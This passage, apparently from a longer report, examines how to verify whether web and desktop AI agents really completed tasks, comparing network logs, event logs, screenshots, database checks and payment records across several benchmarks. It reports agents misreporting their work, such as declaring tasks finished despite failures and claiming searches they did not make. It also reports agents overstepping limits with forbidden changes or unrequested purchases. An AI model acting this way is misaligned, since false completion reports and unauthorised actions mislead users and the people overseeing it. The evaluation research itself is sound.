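The status also doesn't prove that the agent searched properly. In one of ServiceNow's sample answers, the agent reports that no product matched "after checking all 5 pages of results". That sentence goes in the field for error details, which the scoring ignores. An agent that looked at one page and wrote the same sentence would get the same score. If loading each page of results required a request, a checker could catch the false claim by looking for those requests in the HAR file.

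### Events during the run

A HAR file records messages between the browser and the server, and someone has to work out what each one means. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) instead built six mock sites in Russian that record the agent's actions by name, including a bookstore, a hotel search and a rail ticket shop. Whenever the agent does something significant, the site logs a typed event with a name such as "basket_add" and details such as the item and the quantity. The benchmark's 152 tasks contain 521 conditions on such events.

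One task is to buy a ticket from Moscow to St. Petersburg for one passenger on the economy tariff, add it to the cart and pay. It has seven conditions:

1. The agent selected the departure city.
2. It selected the destination.
3. It selected the date.
4. It selected a train.
5. It selected the economy tariff.
6. It added the ticket to the basket.
7. It submitted a payment, and the result was a success.

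An agent that picks the wrong tariff meets six of the seven conditions but scores 0. A researcher can see in the log which condition failed without replaying the run.

Events can record actions that aren't visible in the final state. In an invented example, an agent must use a counter to set the number of hotel guests to two, but two is already the default. The final state is the same whether the agent set the number or never touched the counter, but only setting it leaves an event. Events are therefore useful for testing claims such as "I changed the number of guests to two", which often can't be tested with a database snapshot. They could also show that an agent added the wrong item and then removed it.

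For most conditions, any matching event is enough. Quantities need a different rule because an agent could reach the right number and then change it. Each basket event records the resulting quantity, and the checker compares the condition with the last event for that item. If the agent adds two units and then a third, it fails a task that requires two.

The simplest marketplace task requires only that some item be in the basket, and any "basket_add" event satisfies it. An agent that added a book and then removed it would still pass under the published rule. Checking the final basket would catch this. The conditions also don't cover the order of events. Emelyanov and colleagues say the benchmark cannot express a task that depends on which of two events came first, unless the details of the events reveal it.

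The log records the agent's completion signal separately from the verdict. With one harness (the software that connects a model to the browser), GPT-5.6-luna declared all 152 tasks finished, but the log confirmed only 59%. With a different harness, the same model declared 63.8% finished and the log confirmed 62.5%. Agents can also complete tasks without signaling it, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in 18 of the 87 tasks it completed with the second harness. Completion signals are often bare "done" actions, so the 41-point gap with the first harness doesn't cleanly measure false statements. The comparison does show that the harness can affect how readily an agent declares itself finished.

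An event doesn't prove that anything was stored. These sites send events to a server, but the browser stores the basket, the favourites and the login. A "basket_add" event therefore proves only that the interface registered the addition. The payment system is a mock, so a successful payment event involves no bank. A real shop would have to add this kind of logging to its site itself, and a fault between the logging code and the database could leave an event without an order.

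### What "200 OK" leaves open

A POST request with the right item, quantity and address, followed by a 200 response, is good evidence that the browser submitted the order and received an answer. It leaves several questions about the record:

- Did the server accept the order? Some sites return a 200 along with a page that says "Sorry, this item is out of stock". Services that use GraphQL, a common format for queries, often return a 200 with an error message in the body.
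- Did the server store what the browser sent? It might limit the quantity, replace the address with the account's default, or apply a new price.
- Has the server stored it yet? It may put the order in a queue, reply at once, and hit an error later.
- How many orders are there? If the browser sends the request twice, a careful server recognises the repeat and stores one order, while another server stores two.

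The response may not even come from the shop. Yin and colleagues, for example, inject forged responses. WebArena Verified can also make the opposite error, because it expects a 200 by default and would fail a run in which the server stored the order but the response got lost. A self-hosted test site on a stable connection rarely produces such cases. *WAREX* adds browser, server and network failures to three existing benchmarks, including WebArena, and finds that agents' success rates drop significantly.

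Reading the response body would answer the first question in many cases. For the others, the most useful traffic often comes after the agent places the order. If the agent opens the order history, the browser requests the user's orders from the server, and the response may contain order 1042 with its quantity, price and address. Unless it comes from a cache, that response shows the stored data, much like the forum page that WebArena's check opens. A HAR file can hold the body of such a response, but the fields that ServiceNow documents for its evaluator cover the request and the status code, not the response body.

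## Why can a screenshot show success when the task has failed?

Checkers nearly always have a screenshot because taking one requires only access to the screen, while recording network traffic requires control of the browser and querying the database requires access from the application's owner. But a screenshot captures only what the program displays, and the program holds much more than that.

### Many states, one screen

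As Yang and colleagues' spreadsheet example showed, different program states can produce the same screenshot. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, divide the state of a desktop into five parts:

- what is visible on the screen
- hidden application state, such as the clipboard, the current selection and unsaved edits
- files and other stored data
- running processes, including whether a program has frozen
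- the context of the task, such as a correction from the user

A screenshot is only certain to show the visible part of the application's state. The other parts may leave small traces in the image or none. For example, a saved file and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar.

A judge that sees only a screenshot can be wrong about whether the task is done, however good its vision. For a program state *s*, let *G*(*s*) be 1 if the task is done and 0 if it is not. Suppose that two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ produce the same screenshot, but *G*(*s*₁) = 1 and *G*(*s*₂) = 0. The judge has to give both states the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

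Suppose 100 runs end on the same "Saved" screen, but the application saved the data in only 90 of them. A judge that sees only that screen can do no better than accept all 100 runs. It is then right 90% of the time, but it accepts all ten failed runs.

The limit applies to one particular screenshot. Reloading the page or scrolling down often produces a second one that does distinguish the two states.

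### Five pairs

In each row of this table, the same screen can follow a completed task or a failed one.

| On the screen | Task done | Task failed | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" beside a new title | The server stored the title | The server refused it or never received it | Reloading the page |
| A report with a corrected figure | The corrected file is on the disk | The correction exists only in memory | The title bar, or the file |
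| "Thank you! One blue mug, to: Home" | The order is in the user's account | The order is in a partner's account, whose "Home" is a different address | The account page, or the order record |
| The top half of a completed form | The bottom half is complete too | A required field further down is empty | Scrolling down |
| "Order 1042: confirmed" | The order still stands | The shop has cancelled it, and the page is an old copy from the browser's cache | A fresh request to the server |

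The first row covers the forged responses in Yin and colleagues' benchmark as well as messages that appear too early. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the return, received a forged success response and ended its run at the fifth step without checking the order's status. Forgeries of this type affected 504 of the disturbed runs by the study's six main agents, and 70% of those runs failed. These agents read the page as text, so better vision would not have prevented the failures.

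Reloading the page is the usual way to test whether a change was saved, but the result needs careful interpretation. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that changes a record's title to "Delivery plan v2", tries to save it and sees the new title. The agent then reloads the page and finds the old title. If the save and the reload both went through, the site has probably lost the value. If the agent never activated the Save button, the task has still failed, but the site may be working correctly. If the reload did not finish, the old title doesn't show whether the change was saved.

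An order placed from the wrong account is harder to notice because everything on the thank-you page is true. The shop did accept an order for one blue mug and will send it to an address called "Home". A judge with the whole recording might find the partner's name in the header of an earlier page, but the last frame alone doesn't show whose account was used.

Most screenshots show only the viewport, the part of the page currently in view, so they can miss evidence of an error. If a form rejects a submission because the phone number is missing, the message often appears next to the empty field, which may be off the screen. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the page's structure can expose information that the pixels obscure, while a screenshot keeps visual relationships that the accessibility tree leaves out.

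### Errors that come from the recording

So far the screenshot has at least been a faithful image of the right moment. Often it isn't.

Some recordings store the frame from before each action, and others store the frame from after it. Suppose an agent clicks "Place order" at step 12 and declares the task done at step 13. If the frames come from before each action, frame 12 shows the checkout form and frame 13 shows the result of the click. A checker that assumes the opposite will mistake the form in frame 12 for the result. If the agent runs out of steps right after the click, such a recording contains no frame of the result. Sun and colleagues specify the convention for each dataset because a frame from before the action is only asserted evidence of its result.

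A frame from after the action can still come too early. Ikeura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WaitLens*, studied this at Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services. Testers there marked when the app had responded to each of 3,868 interactions with enough information for the next step. Ikeura and colleagues then calculated how often a fixed wait would have produced a screenshot from before that moment:

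| Wait after the action | Screenshots taken too early |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 71.79% |
| 2 seconds | 23.60% |
| 3 seconds | 13.16% |
| 5 seconds | 8.04% |
| 10 seconds | 2.25% |
| 20 seconds | 0.13% |

The figures depend on the phones and the network. In a separate sample from cheap phones on slow connections, the median response took almost seven seconds.

A blank page or a spinner is easy to recognise, but some screens look finished while they are still changing. On one page, the first service in a list changed after the list and the purchase buttons had appeared. On another, the price of a voucher changed. Ikeura and colleagues asked two general-purpose models, one small and one large, whether screens were ready, and both called about 75% of the unready ones ready. A small model they trained for this task made the same mistake on about 25%.

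A recorder that controls the browser can do better than a fixed wait. *ProgramDistill* (2026), a method for turning web apps into programming tasks, records the page once no tracked request is pending and the DOM has stayed unchanged for 400 milliseconds. If this takes longer than ten seconds, it drops the run from its verified collection. Under this rule, the recorder would normally wait for the server's response even if a "Saved" message appeared first. The rule doesn't catch a click that the page ignored, because the page sends no request and settles immediately.

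The decisive evidence can also appear and disappear between two frames. If a message stays up for three seconds and the recorder takes a frame every ten seconds, at times unrelated to the message, the chance of catching it is 30%. Missing an error message is worse than missing a confirmation, because a failed run may then look fine, whereas a missed confirmation makes a successful run look unfinished.

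Agents can also act on outdated screenshots while they work. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had an agent try to click a notification before it disappeared. The agent succeeded 96% of the time when the interface waited for it to think. When the interface kept running, the agent succeeded less often as the notification's lifetime got shorter. In one recorded run, the notification had already disappeared when the agent decided to click it, but the agent's latest screenshot still showed it.

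Shrinking a screenshot can also hide signs that a task failed. Sun and colleagues shrank screenshots to 1,280 pixels on the longer side for the judges they compared. Some editors mark unsaved changes with an asterisk. On a 4K screen, which is 3,840 pixels wide, an asterisk 12 pixels tall would shrink to four pixels. Enlarging the image afterwards doesn't restore the lost detail.

Judges rarely receive every frame either. One of the three judges in that comparison looked at the last three frames, another at up to six, and the third at up to eight. In one phone recording, a map that appeared 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent chose. The final answer read well, and two of the three judges passed the run.

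Even a full recording is sometimes not enough to judge a run. Dong and colleagues used the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots to review 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, and could not reach a verdict on five of them (3.3%). They had picked runs with step-by-step screenshots, so the share is probably higher for sparser recordings.

### When the screenshot is the better evidence

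All this might suggest always preferring the database. But some requirements are about what a person would see.

In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, an agent had to centre some text, and its recording ended with a finished export. Every judge they compared accepted the run, but their own verifier went back to a frame that showed the preview and found the text at the top. A check that the exported file existed would also have passed the run, and it would miss errors in colour, slide layout or the look of a chart in the same way. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on software testing, cites the OS-Harm benchmark as showing that checks of program state can miss failures visible only in the rendered output.

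A database can also contain a record that other users can't see. Suppose a forum holds posts by new members until a moderator approves them. The agent reports "Your question is now on the forum", and the table of posts contains the question, but other members can't read it. A screenshot from another member's account would show this, but one from the user's own account might not, since many sites show people their own pending posts.

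Sometimes the screenshot is right and the state query checks the wrong place. Suppose the user asks for a photo of a receipt. The agent takes one with a camera app that saves to a folder called "Pictures", and a later screenshot shows it in the phone's gallery. The checker lists only DCIM, the usual folder for camera images on Android, finds nothing new and marks the run as failed. In their instructions to the verifier, Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that photos are saved in DCIM. They also report that a model can write check scripts that query the wrong location if it hasn't inspected the application first.

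Screenshots taken during a run, like Emelyanov and colleagues' event logs, can preserve things that are gone by the end. If an agent orders the wrong mug, cancels it and orders the right one, the screenshots may show the wrong order and its cancellation even if the shop deletes cancelled orders.

Often there is no alternative to screenshots, because some applications give programs no usable way to read their data. Screenshots also don't require software on the device. In Ikeura and colleagues' main test, more than half of the interactions came from cameras pointed at phone screens.

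### How well do models read a change on the screen?

A judge that works from screenshots has to work out what happened between them. *Desktop-Delta Bench* tests this skill separately from whether the task was done. Pillai and colleagues recorded people doing office work on Linux desktops, in 50 kinds of task and about 15 applications, and made two sorts of puzzle from the recordings:

- The model gets three shuffled screenshots and must put them in order. In 105 of the 463 puzzles, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, and the model has to exclude it.
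- The model gets one screenshot from before an action and one from after. It must say whether the person clicked, dragged, scrolled, typed or pressed a key command, and give the details. There are 1,550 of these pairs.

The tests covered eight models in July 2026, so newer ones may do better. The best score for ordering three screenshots from the same recording was 65.1%, by Gemini 3.6 Flash, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Spotting the decoy was much easier, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so up to 97.1% of the time. Two of the weaker models often returned the screenshots in the order they received them, which accounted for roughly 40% of their errors.

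In the before-and-after puzzles, models were good at recognising clicks and typing, but for key commands the best model named the exact keys only 46.4% of the time. This matters for checking completion because a key command such as Ctrl+S may determine whether a document is saved, yet it can leave the screen almost unchanged.

Pillai and colleagues also report ordering scores separately for recordings that involve hidden state, such as saving a document, closing it and reopening it to check. These are the averages for the four commercial models:

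| Model | All recordings | Hidden state | Hidden state, with the task instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 62.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59.4% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.2% | 51.4% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 39.2% | 43.4% |

Hidden state probably made so little difference because of how the puzzles were selected. Human reviewers kept a set of three screenshots only if the images supported a single order, so the hidden part had to leave some visible trace. They also excluded before-and-after pairs that were ambiguous or fitted more than one action, which left only 1,550 of 2,732 candidates. The benchmark therefore measures how well models read images that contain the answer, not how often real screenshots contain it.

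All four models did better on hidden state when they knew the task, perhaps because an instruction to save and reopen a file indicates what to look for. Knowing the task could also mislead a model that is judging completion, because a model that expects a save may assume it happened.

The web results look similar. *EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model configurations on 3,000 puzzles built from recordings of people using websites. The best scored 60.4 on the benchmark's own scale, and neither larger models nor models specialised in interfaces were reliably better. Neither benchmark tests whether models can tell if a task succeeded, so these scores don't show how often models misjudge completion.

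### Weighing an image

Take three frames from the run that ended with "I ordered one blue mug for $18 to your home address":

| Frame | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout form with quantity 1, before the click on "Place order" | The agent was about to order one mug | Whether any order exists |
| The thank-you page, after the click | The site displayed a confirmation | Whether the shop stored the order, and with which details |
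| The order history, freshly loaded, with order 1042 for one blue mug at $18 to "Home" | The shop's records contain this order | Which address "Home" stands for, and whether there is a second order further down |

To weigh a frame like these, a checker can go through the following rules:

1. Write down only what is legible in the image. "The page displays 'Saved'" is an observation, while "the file is saved" is an inference.
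2. Establish when the recorder took the frame: before or after the action, and before or after the page had settled. If the recording doesn't make this clear, the frame can't show the action's effect.
3. Match the frame to one statement in the report or one requirement of the task. The thank-you page may support "I placed an order" and still be useless for the delivery address.
4. Ask whether the same image could have appeared if that statement were false. If it easily could, look for a frame from after a reload, or read the stored data.
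5. Don't treat a missing confirmation as proof of failure, or a missing error message as proof of success, unless the frames are close enough together to have caught it.
6. If the requirement is about appearance, use the image as the main evidence, at full size and from the finished product instead of the editor.

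## What can be checked on live websites, where the database is closed?

On a real shop's website, only the shop can query the table of orders. A user who sent an agent to buy a blue mug can check their account with the shop, their email and their bank statement. The agent's developer may have only the recording of the run, because the account and the mailbox belong to the user.

The shop can't always confirm an agent's claim that it placed an order. PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail's Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* reports a survey for Visa Acceptance Solutions in which 23% of merchants could clearly identify both visits and purchases by AI agents. Another 21% could recognise the visits but could not connect them to completed purchases. A shop in this second group could confirm that order 1042 exists, but not whether the agent or the user placed it.

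### From the thank-you page to the bank statement

| Evidence | Who issues it | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation page | The shop's site, through the agent's browser | The site displayed a confirmation | It may appear too early, or belong to an older order |
| Order number | Usually the shop's server | The shop opened an order record | Some shops assign a number before payment, and an agent can copy an old one |
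| Order history, opened in a new session | The shop's server | The account contains this order, with these details | The shop may cancel the order later, and orders placed as a guest may be missing |
| Confirmation email | The shop's mail system | The shop had registered the order when it sent the email | Some emails only acknowledge a request, and the email stays in the mailbox after a cancellation |
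| Notification or reply from the shop's programming interface | The shop's order system | The status of the order, in a form that a program can read | "Created" may mean unpaid, and the shop may send one notification twice |
| Card authorisation | The user's bank | The bank approved a payment of this amount to this shop | The shop may never create the order |
| Settled charge | The user's bank | The shop collected the money | It doesn't list the items, and a refund can follow |

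The first five rows run roughly from weak to strong evidence of an order, though the order history and the email have different strengths. The history is up to date, while the shop's email doesn't pass through the agent's browser, so a forged or premature thank-you page would not produce one. The last two rows are strong evidence of a payment, but an $18 charge doesn't show whether the agent ordered the blue mug or the green one.

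Checking the order history in a new session avoids cached pages. If the agent ordered from a partner's account, the order will be missing when the user signs in. As with a database, the checker also needs a copy of the history from before the run.

Card payments are harder to interpret because they happen in two stages. The bank first authorises the $18 and reserves the money, and the shop collects it later, often when it ships the mug. A missing charge on the first day therefore doesn't mean the order failed. If the shop's server crashes after the authorisation, the user may see a pending charge for an order that doesn't exist. Two pending charges of $18 could mean that the agent ordered two mugs, or that one attempt failed and another worked. Even a settled charge can be reversed, since Visa and Mastercard both allow disputes for about 120 days, according to ATXP's *Agent Payment Dispute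 Resolution*.

None of this records what the agent saw before it bought. de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, describe a resort whose page lists a nightly rate, including a mandatory charge, but doesn't mention tax. If an agent books a room there and the bill exceeds the budget, the only record of the displayed terms is the agent's own. The researchers assessed 330 online stores and could determine the full price at only 18, though many of the stores also yielded too little evidence to rank.

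A checker may be unable to read a live site at all. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues could not read the home pages of 105 of 555 merchant sites with either of two tools that openly identified themselves as automated. Among retail sites, the share was 29%. If a shop blocks a checker from the order history, the checker has no evidence about the order and should not mark the run as failed.

### What a payment protocol records

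Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an attempt to create better evidence while the purchase happens. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. If the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent assembles the purchase, and the shop returns a digitally signed description of it, called the checkout.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code instead of a language model. The user reviews the purchase there and approves it.
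3. The approval produces two signed records. The Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment for it.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential. The shop verifies the Checkout Mandate and starts the payment.
5. The shop issues a checkout receipt, and its payment processor issues a signed payment receipt.

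Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If someone later changed the quantity from one to two, the hash would no longer match.

If the user will be absent, they sign "open" mandates in advance. These contain constraints, such as a maximum price, and specify the agent's key. The agent later signs the final mandates with that key, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against the constraints. To prevent several purchases on one approval, the agent may present further open mandates only after receiving a rejection for the previous one.

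A checkout receipt is better evidence than a thank-you page because it comes from the shop and refers to a specific purchase. But the shop must also issue a receipt when it rejects a purchase, so a checker has to read the receipt, not just confirm that it exists.

The earlier v0.1 specification of AP2 lists common disputes and the evidence for each. Applied to the mug, with the limits of the evidence added, they look like this:

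| Dispute | What the records can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved the mug and later calls the charge fraud | The user's key signed the approval | Whether the user was the person holding the device |
| The agent chose blue instead of green, and the user approved the cart | The user approved a blue mug | Whether the user had asked for green |
| The agent, acting alone, paid $25 under a signed limit of $20 | The purchase broke the limit | Who has to pay |
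| The shop took the money and sent nothing | The shop accepted the order and the payment | Whether a parcel arrived, which takes delivery records |
| A thief took over the account and used the agent | Which key signed, and when | Who was behind it, which takes login data |

The records are weakest as evidence that the purchase matched what the user wanted. The agent writes the contents of the mandates, and the v0.2 specification doesn't specify how it should work out what the user wants. If the user asked for a microwave-safe mug and the agent left out "microwave-safe", every signature and hash could be valid even if the mug it bought can't go in the microwave. Version 0.1 included a "prompt playback", in which the agent restates its understanding of the request in plain language for the user to sign. The user could notice the omission there, but only if they read it carefully.

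Most shopping by GUI agents doesn't produce these records. AP2 works inside a commerce protocol that the shop has to support, and an agent that clicks through an ordinary checkout with a saved card creates no mandates. Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies.

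AP2 leaves the payment networks to decide who bears the loss. American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026). Such a promise can get the user's money back even when the records don't establish what the user wanted.

### Visa's test of shopping agents

On 5 November, Visa (2026) published a test of whether agents buy what people want. In the test, 22 models from 12 labs made three attempts at each of 15 shopping scenarios, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance, for a total of 990 runs.

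In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), the customer in each scenario was an AI agent that volunteered only some of its requirements. In one TV scenario, the customer mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended. The model had to ask to find out the budget and the other requirements, including support for certain video formats and for gaming. To pass, the model had to uncover every requirement and then make the correct decision, which could be to buy nothing.

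| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Runs that passed, all models | 57.2% |
| Runs that passed, best models | 82.2% |
| Runs that passed, worst model | 28.9% |
| Cases in which a model passed all three attempts at a scenario | 34.2% |
| Failed runs that still ended in a purchase | 54% |

The test measured failed tasks, not false reports. An agent that bought an unsuitable TV and said "I bought this TV" failed the task but told the truth about the purchase. Some of the purchases in the last row may have suited the customer, because a model that skipped a question failed even if it happened to buy a suitable product.

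Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of that gap follows from the scoring rule, since agents had to uncover the requirements to pass. Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement. Until then, the test can't show whether an agent that reported placing an order actually did.

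### Judging runs on sites that keep changing

Researchers who test agents on live sites mostly rely on recordings and human reviewers. WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people audit every task and found 11 shortcomings in the wording of the tasks and in how researchers run them.

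Many of the problems come from fixed dates, which appeared in more than 75 tasks. A hotel can't be booked for a date that has passed, for example. Researchers moved the dates forward by different amounts, which changes the difficulty, because a date eight months away may require many more clicks in a calendar. Pages also vary with the visitor's location. ESPN shows or hides some sports depending on the country, and European visitors may first have to deal with a cookie banner.

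Sites also block agents with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Some studies counted a blocked run as a failure, while others didn't report how they handled it. Developers also differed in which tasks they removed. The makers of Browser Use, a web agent, removed 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues considered many of these difficult but possible.

Browser Use's scoring could also inflate the success rate. A program first labelled each run as a success, a failure or unknown, and people then reviewed only the failures and unknowns. If 70 of 100 runs succeeded, and the program wrongly passed ten failures and wrongly failed ten successes, it would still report 70 successes. Reviewers who rechecked only the 30 runs it failed would correct the ten wrong failures but miss the ten wrong passes, raising the score to 80.

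*Emergence WebVoyager* is a revised set of 535 tasks with stricter rules:

- Each task names the website that the agent must use, and a script sets its dates relative to the day of the test.
- A person may help only with CAPTCHAs, and only on a site that the task needs.
- Testers may repeat a run only if something outside the agent caused the failure, such as an outage.
- Testers record a video and save the final answer, and two researchers judge each run against written criteria.

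Akkil and colleagues prefer human reviewers because the best automatic judges for WebVoyager disagreed with people on 20% to 40% of runs. The two reviewers agreed 95.9% of the time, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two people who watch the same video of a misleading confirmation page may both pass the run.

Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. The 18-point gap doesn't measure how much OpenAI's scoring inflated its figure, because the revised benchmark has different tasks, some of them harder, and OpenAI had left out an unknown number of the original ones.

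The revision also reworded tasks that seemed to require a purchase but often only meant finding something. "Book a highly-rated hotel" near the Louvre became "find a highly-rated hotel". The agent then never makes a booking, and the task is easier to judge because reviewers can compare the agent's answer with the pages in the video.

### Stopping before payment

Completing purchases in a test costs money, takes rooms and stock from real customers, and leaves orders that someone has to cancel. A real employer would have to read any job applications the test submitted. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test agents closer to the end of such tasks without these effects. Its 153 tasks on 144 live sites include purchases, reservations and applications.

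A person first completes each task and identifies the network request that would finalize it. When an agent later sends the same kind of request, the test software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the server. A language model then compares the run and the saved request with the human example. For the mug, this comparison could show that the agent had tried to order two instead of one.

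The method requires a single final request that the software can safely block. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded paid subscriptions, payments without a safe point to intervene, and processes that make irreversible changes along the way. They also excluded tasks that require a government ID or a code sent to a phone. The excluded tasks include some where a false report would do the most harm.

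The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 33.3% of the tasks. Newer models may do much better. Six of the models often reached the final confirmation but didn't send the request. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though a user might want an agent to stop and ask before spending money.

If a test blocks the request that would place an order, it can't measure anything that would have followed. The shop never checks the stock, the bank never receives the payment, and there is no order for the shop to duplicate or cancel. The agent's final report is also hard to interpret. If the agent reports "order placed", the report is false, but only because the test prevented the order. Such a test could show how agents report an order that silently failed, but not how accurately they describe one that went through.

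Measuring that takes real purchases and access to the merchant's records. Visa (2026) announced on 2 July that agents had made live purchases on the websites of participating European merchants. If those merchants cooperated, a tester could compare each agent's report with the merchant's record of the order.

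## How often do agents report completion when the state shows failure?

Researchers need access to the application's state to count false reports, so nearly all the figures come from software they host themselves. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated over failed tasks or over success reports. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 80, and reports success on those 80 and on 18 of the 20 it failed. Then 90% of its failures ended in a false report, but only 18 of its 98 success reports, about 18%, were false. A user who has just read "order placed" needs the second figure, because it estimates the chance that the report is false.

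### One task, run twice

The most detailed measurement comes from BreakingWeb, whose evaluator compares each site's data before and after the run. Yin and colleagues wrote 519 tasks for seven self-hosted sites: copies of Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Booking.com and the stock-trading app Robinhood, plus a course site and a patient portal. Each agent attempts every task twice, once on the normal site and once with a fault added. The instruction and the required data changes stay the same, so a lower pass rate on the faulty site is due to the fault.

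A competent user must be able to notice each fault and work around it. In one task, the agent must put the cheapest electronics item, a $7.99 cable, in the cart. In the disturbed version, the shop also sells three similar cables at the same price, and the first two requests to add an item fail even though the shop reports success. An agent that opens the cart will find it empty and can try again.

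Across six agents that read pages as text, the faults lowered the pass rate by 22.9 points on average. The drop was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (27.6 points) and smallest for GPT-5.4 mini (17.9 points), which had fewer passes to lose because it passed only 33.1% of the tasks on the normal sites. Each agent failed nearly half of the tasks it had solved without the fault.

People coped better, passing 76.4% of a sample of 140 tasks on the normal sites and 66.4% on the disturbed ones. When they repeated each task immediately, their pass rates rose to 80.7% and 75.0%. The first attempts are the fairer comparison with the agents, which kept no memory between runs. People failed almost a quarter of the tasks on the normal sites at first, so some failures may come from unclear instructions or overly strict checks. When a second person repeated some of the tasks, the two people's results matched only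 68.6% of the time.

### When the server's answer is false

Forged success was the most damaging common fault. It caused failures in 62% to 94% of the affected runs, depending on the model, and GPT-5.4 mini had the highest failure rate.

Such a forgery fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro in the item-return task, although reopening the order would have shown that the shop had no record of a return. The same model got full marks on the task on the normal site. That success is weak evidence that the agent checks its work, because an agent that never checks also passes when the server's response is accurate.

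In a smaller experiment with three agents, Yin and colleagues made the site drop each agent's first zero, one, two or three requests while reporting success. The pass rate fell with each additional dropped request. An agent can recover from one dropped request by checking once and trying again, but it has to keep checking to recover from three.

### Belief failures, action failures and overreach

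Yin and colleagues sort the failed runs into three classes, using fixed rules. They also tested three agents that saw only screenshots.

| Class | How the run ended | Agents reading text | Agents seeing screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief failure | The agent declared the run finished, but a required change was missing | 75% | 42% |
| Action failure | The agent got stuck repeating an action, or stopped within a few steps without declaring the run finished | 7% | 57% |
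| Overreach | The agent made every required change but also a forbidden one | 18% | Under 1% |

The text agents choose page elements by identifier, so their clicks rarely miss. They usually reach the end of a process, and the remaining risk is that they accept a misleading page as proof of completion. Their instructions did tell them to verify that the task was complete before sending a final message.

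The screenshot agents have to work out the coordinates of each click. Unlike the text agents, they don't receive the page's address or the error message from their last action. Many kept clicking the same thing until they ran out of steps. Even on the normal sites they passed only 10% to 34% of the tasks, and they reported finishing only 40% to 60% of the disturbed runs. Overreach was rare because a run can count as overreach only if the agent makes every required change.

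The share of belief failures varies with the model as well as with what the agent sees. When working from screenshots, 66% of GPT-5.4's classified failures were belief failures, compared with 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The percentages also leave out failed runs that fit none of the classes, most of which ended without a declaration. Based on the pass rates, about 250 of the text agents' roughly 2,090 failures were unclassified. Including them would lower the share of belief failures from 75% to about 66%.

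### What the 54% to 85% measures

The table gives the paper's headline figure for each agent, next to the overall failure rates. The last column is calculated from the paper's pass rates and failure classes.

| Agent | All runs that failed, normal sites | All runs that failed, disturbed sites | Declared runs that failed, disturbed sites | Failed runs that the agent declared finished, disturbed sites |
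|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.9% | 55.5% | 54% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.8% | 57.4% | 57% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 64.9% | 65% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.9% | 84.8% | 85% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.5% | 68.4% | 55% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.7% | 71.9% | 58% | 52% |

The paper labels the fourth column "FPR", for false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of failed cases that a test accepts, which is the last column here. The two columns differ greatly. By the usual definition, the Gemini and GPT agents have a false-positive rate of nearly 100%. They declared almost every run finished, so their declarations give almost no information about whether they succeeded.

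The two Claude agents look more cautious, but they were also the slowest, and some of their runs hit the time limit. A run that the software cuts off is no sign of honesty. (The paper's text says that five of the six agents finished nearly all their disturbed runs and that only Sonnet 4.6 fell short, at 65%. Its failure counts imply about two thirds for Opus 4.7 as well.)

Yin and colleagues report the share of runs declared finished that had failed, but only for the disturbed sites. The failure rates in the second column give a rough estimate for the normal sites. If the Gemini and GPT agents declared runs finished as readily there as on the disturbed sites, between 28% and 67% of their declarations were wrong without any added fault. The Claude agents' failure rates probably overestimate their share of wrong declarations, since they include runs that ended without a declaration.

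The 54% to 85% range also includes overreach, where the agent makes changes the task didn't ask for but its report can still be true. In the invoice task, an agent that also changes a sixth message fails, even though its report "I marked the five invoices as read" is true. Counting only runs in which a required change was missing lowers the range to about 40% to 72%.

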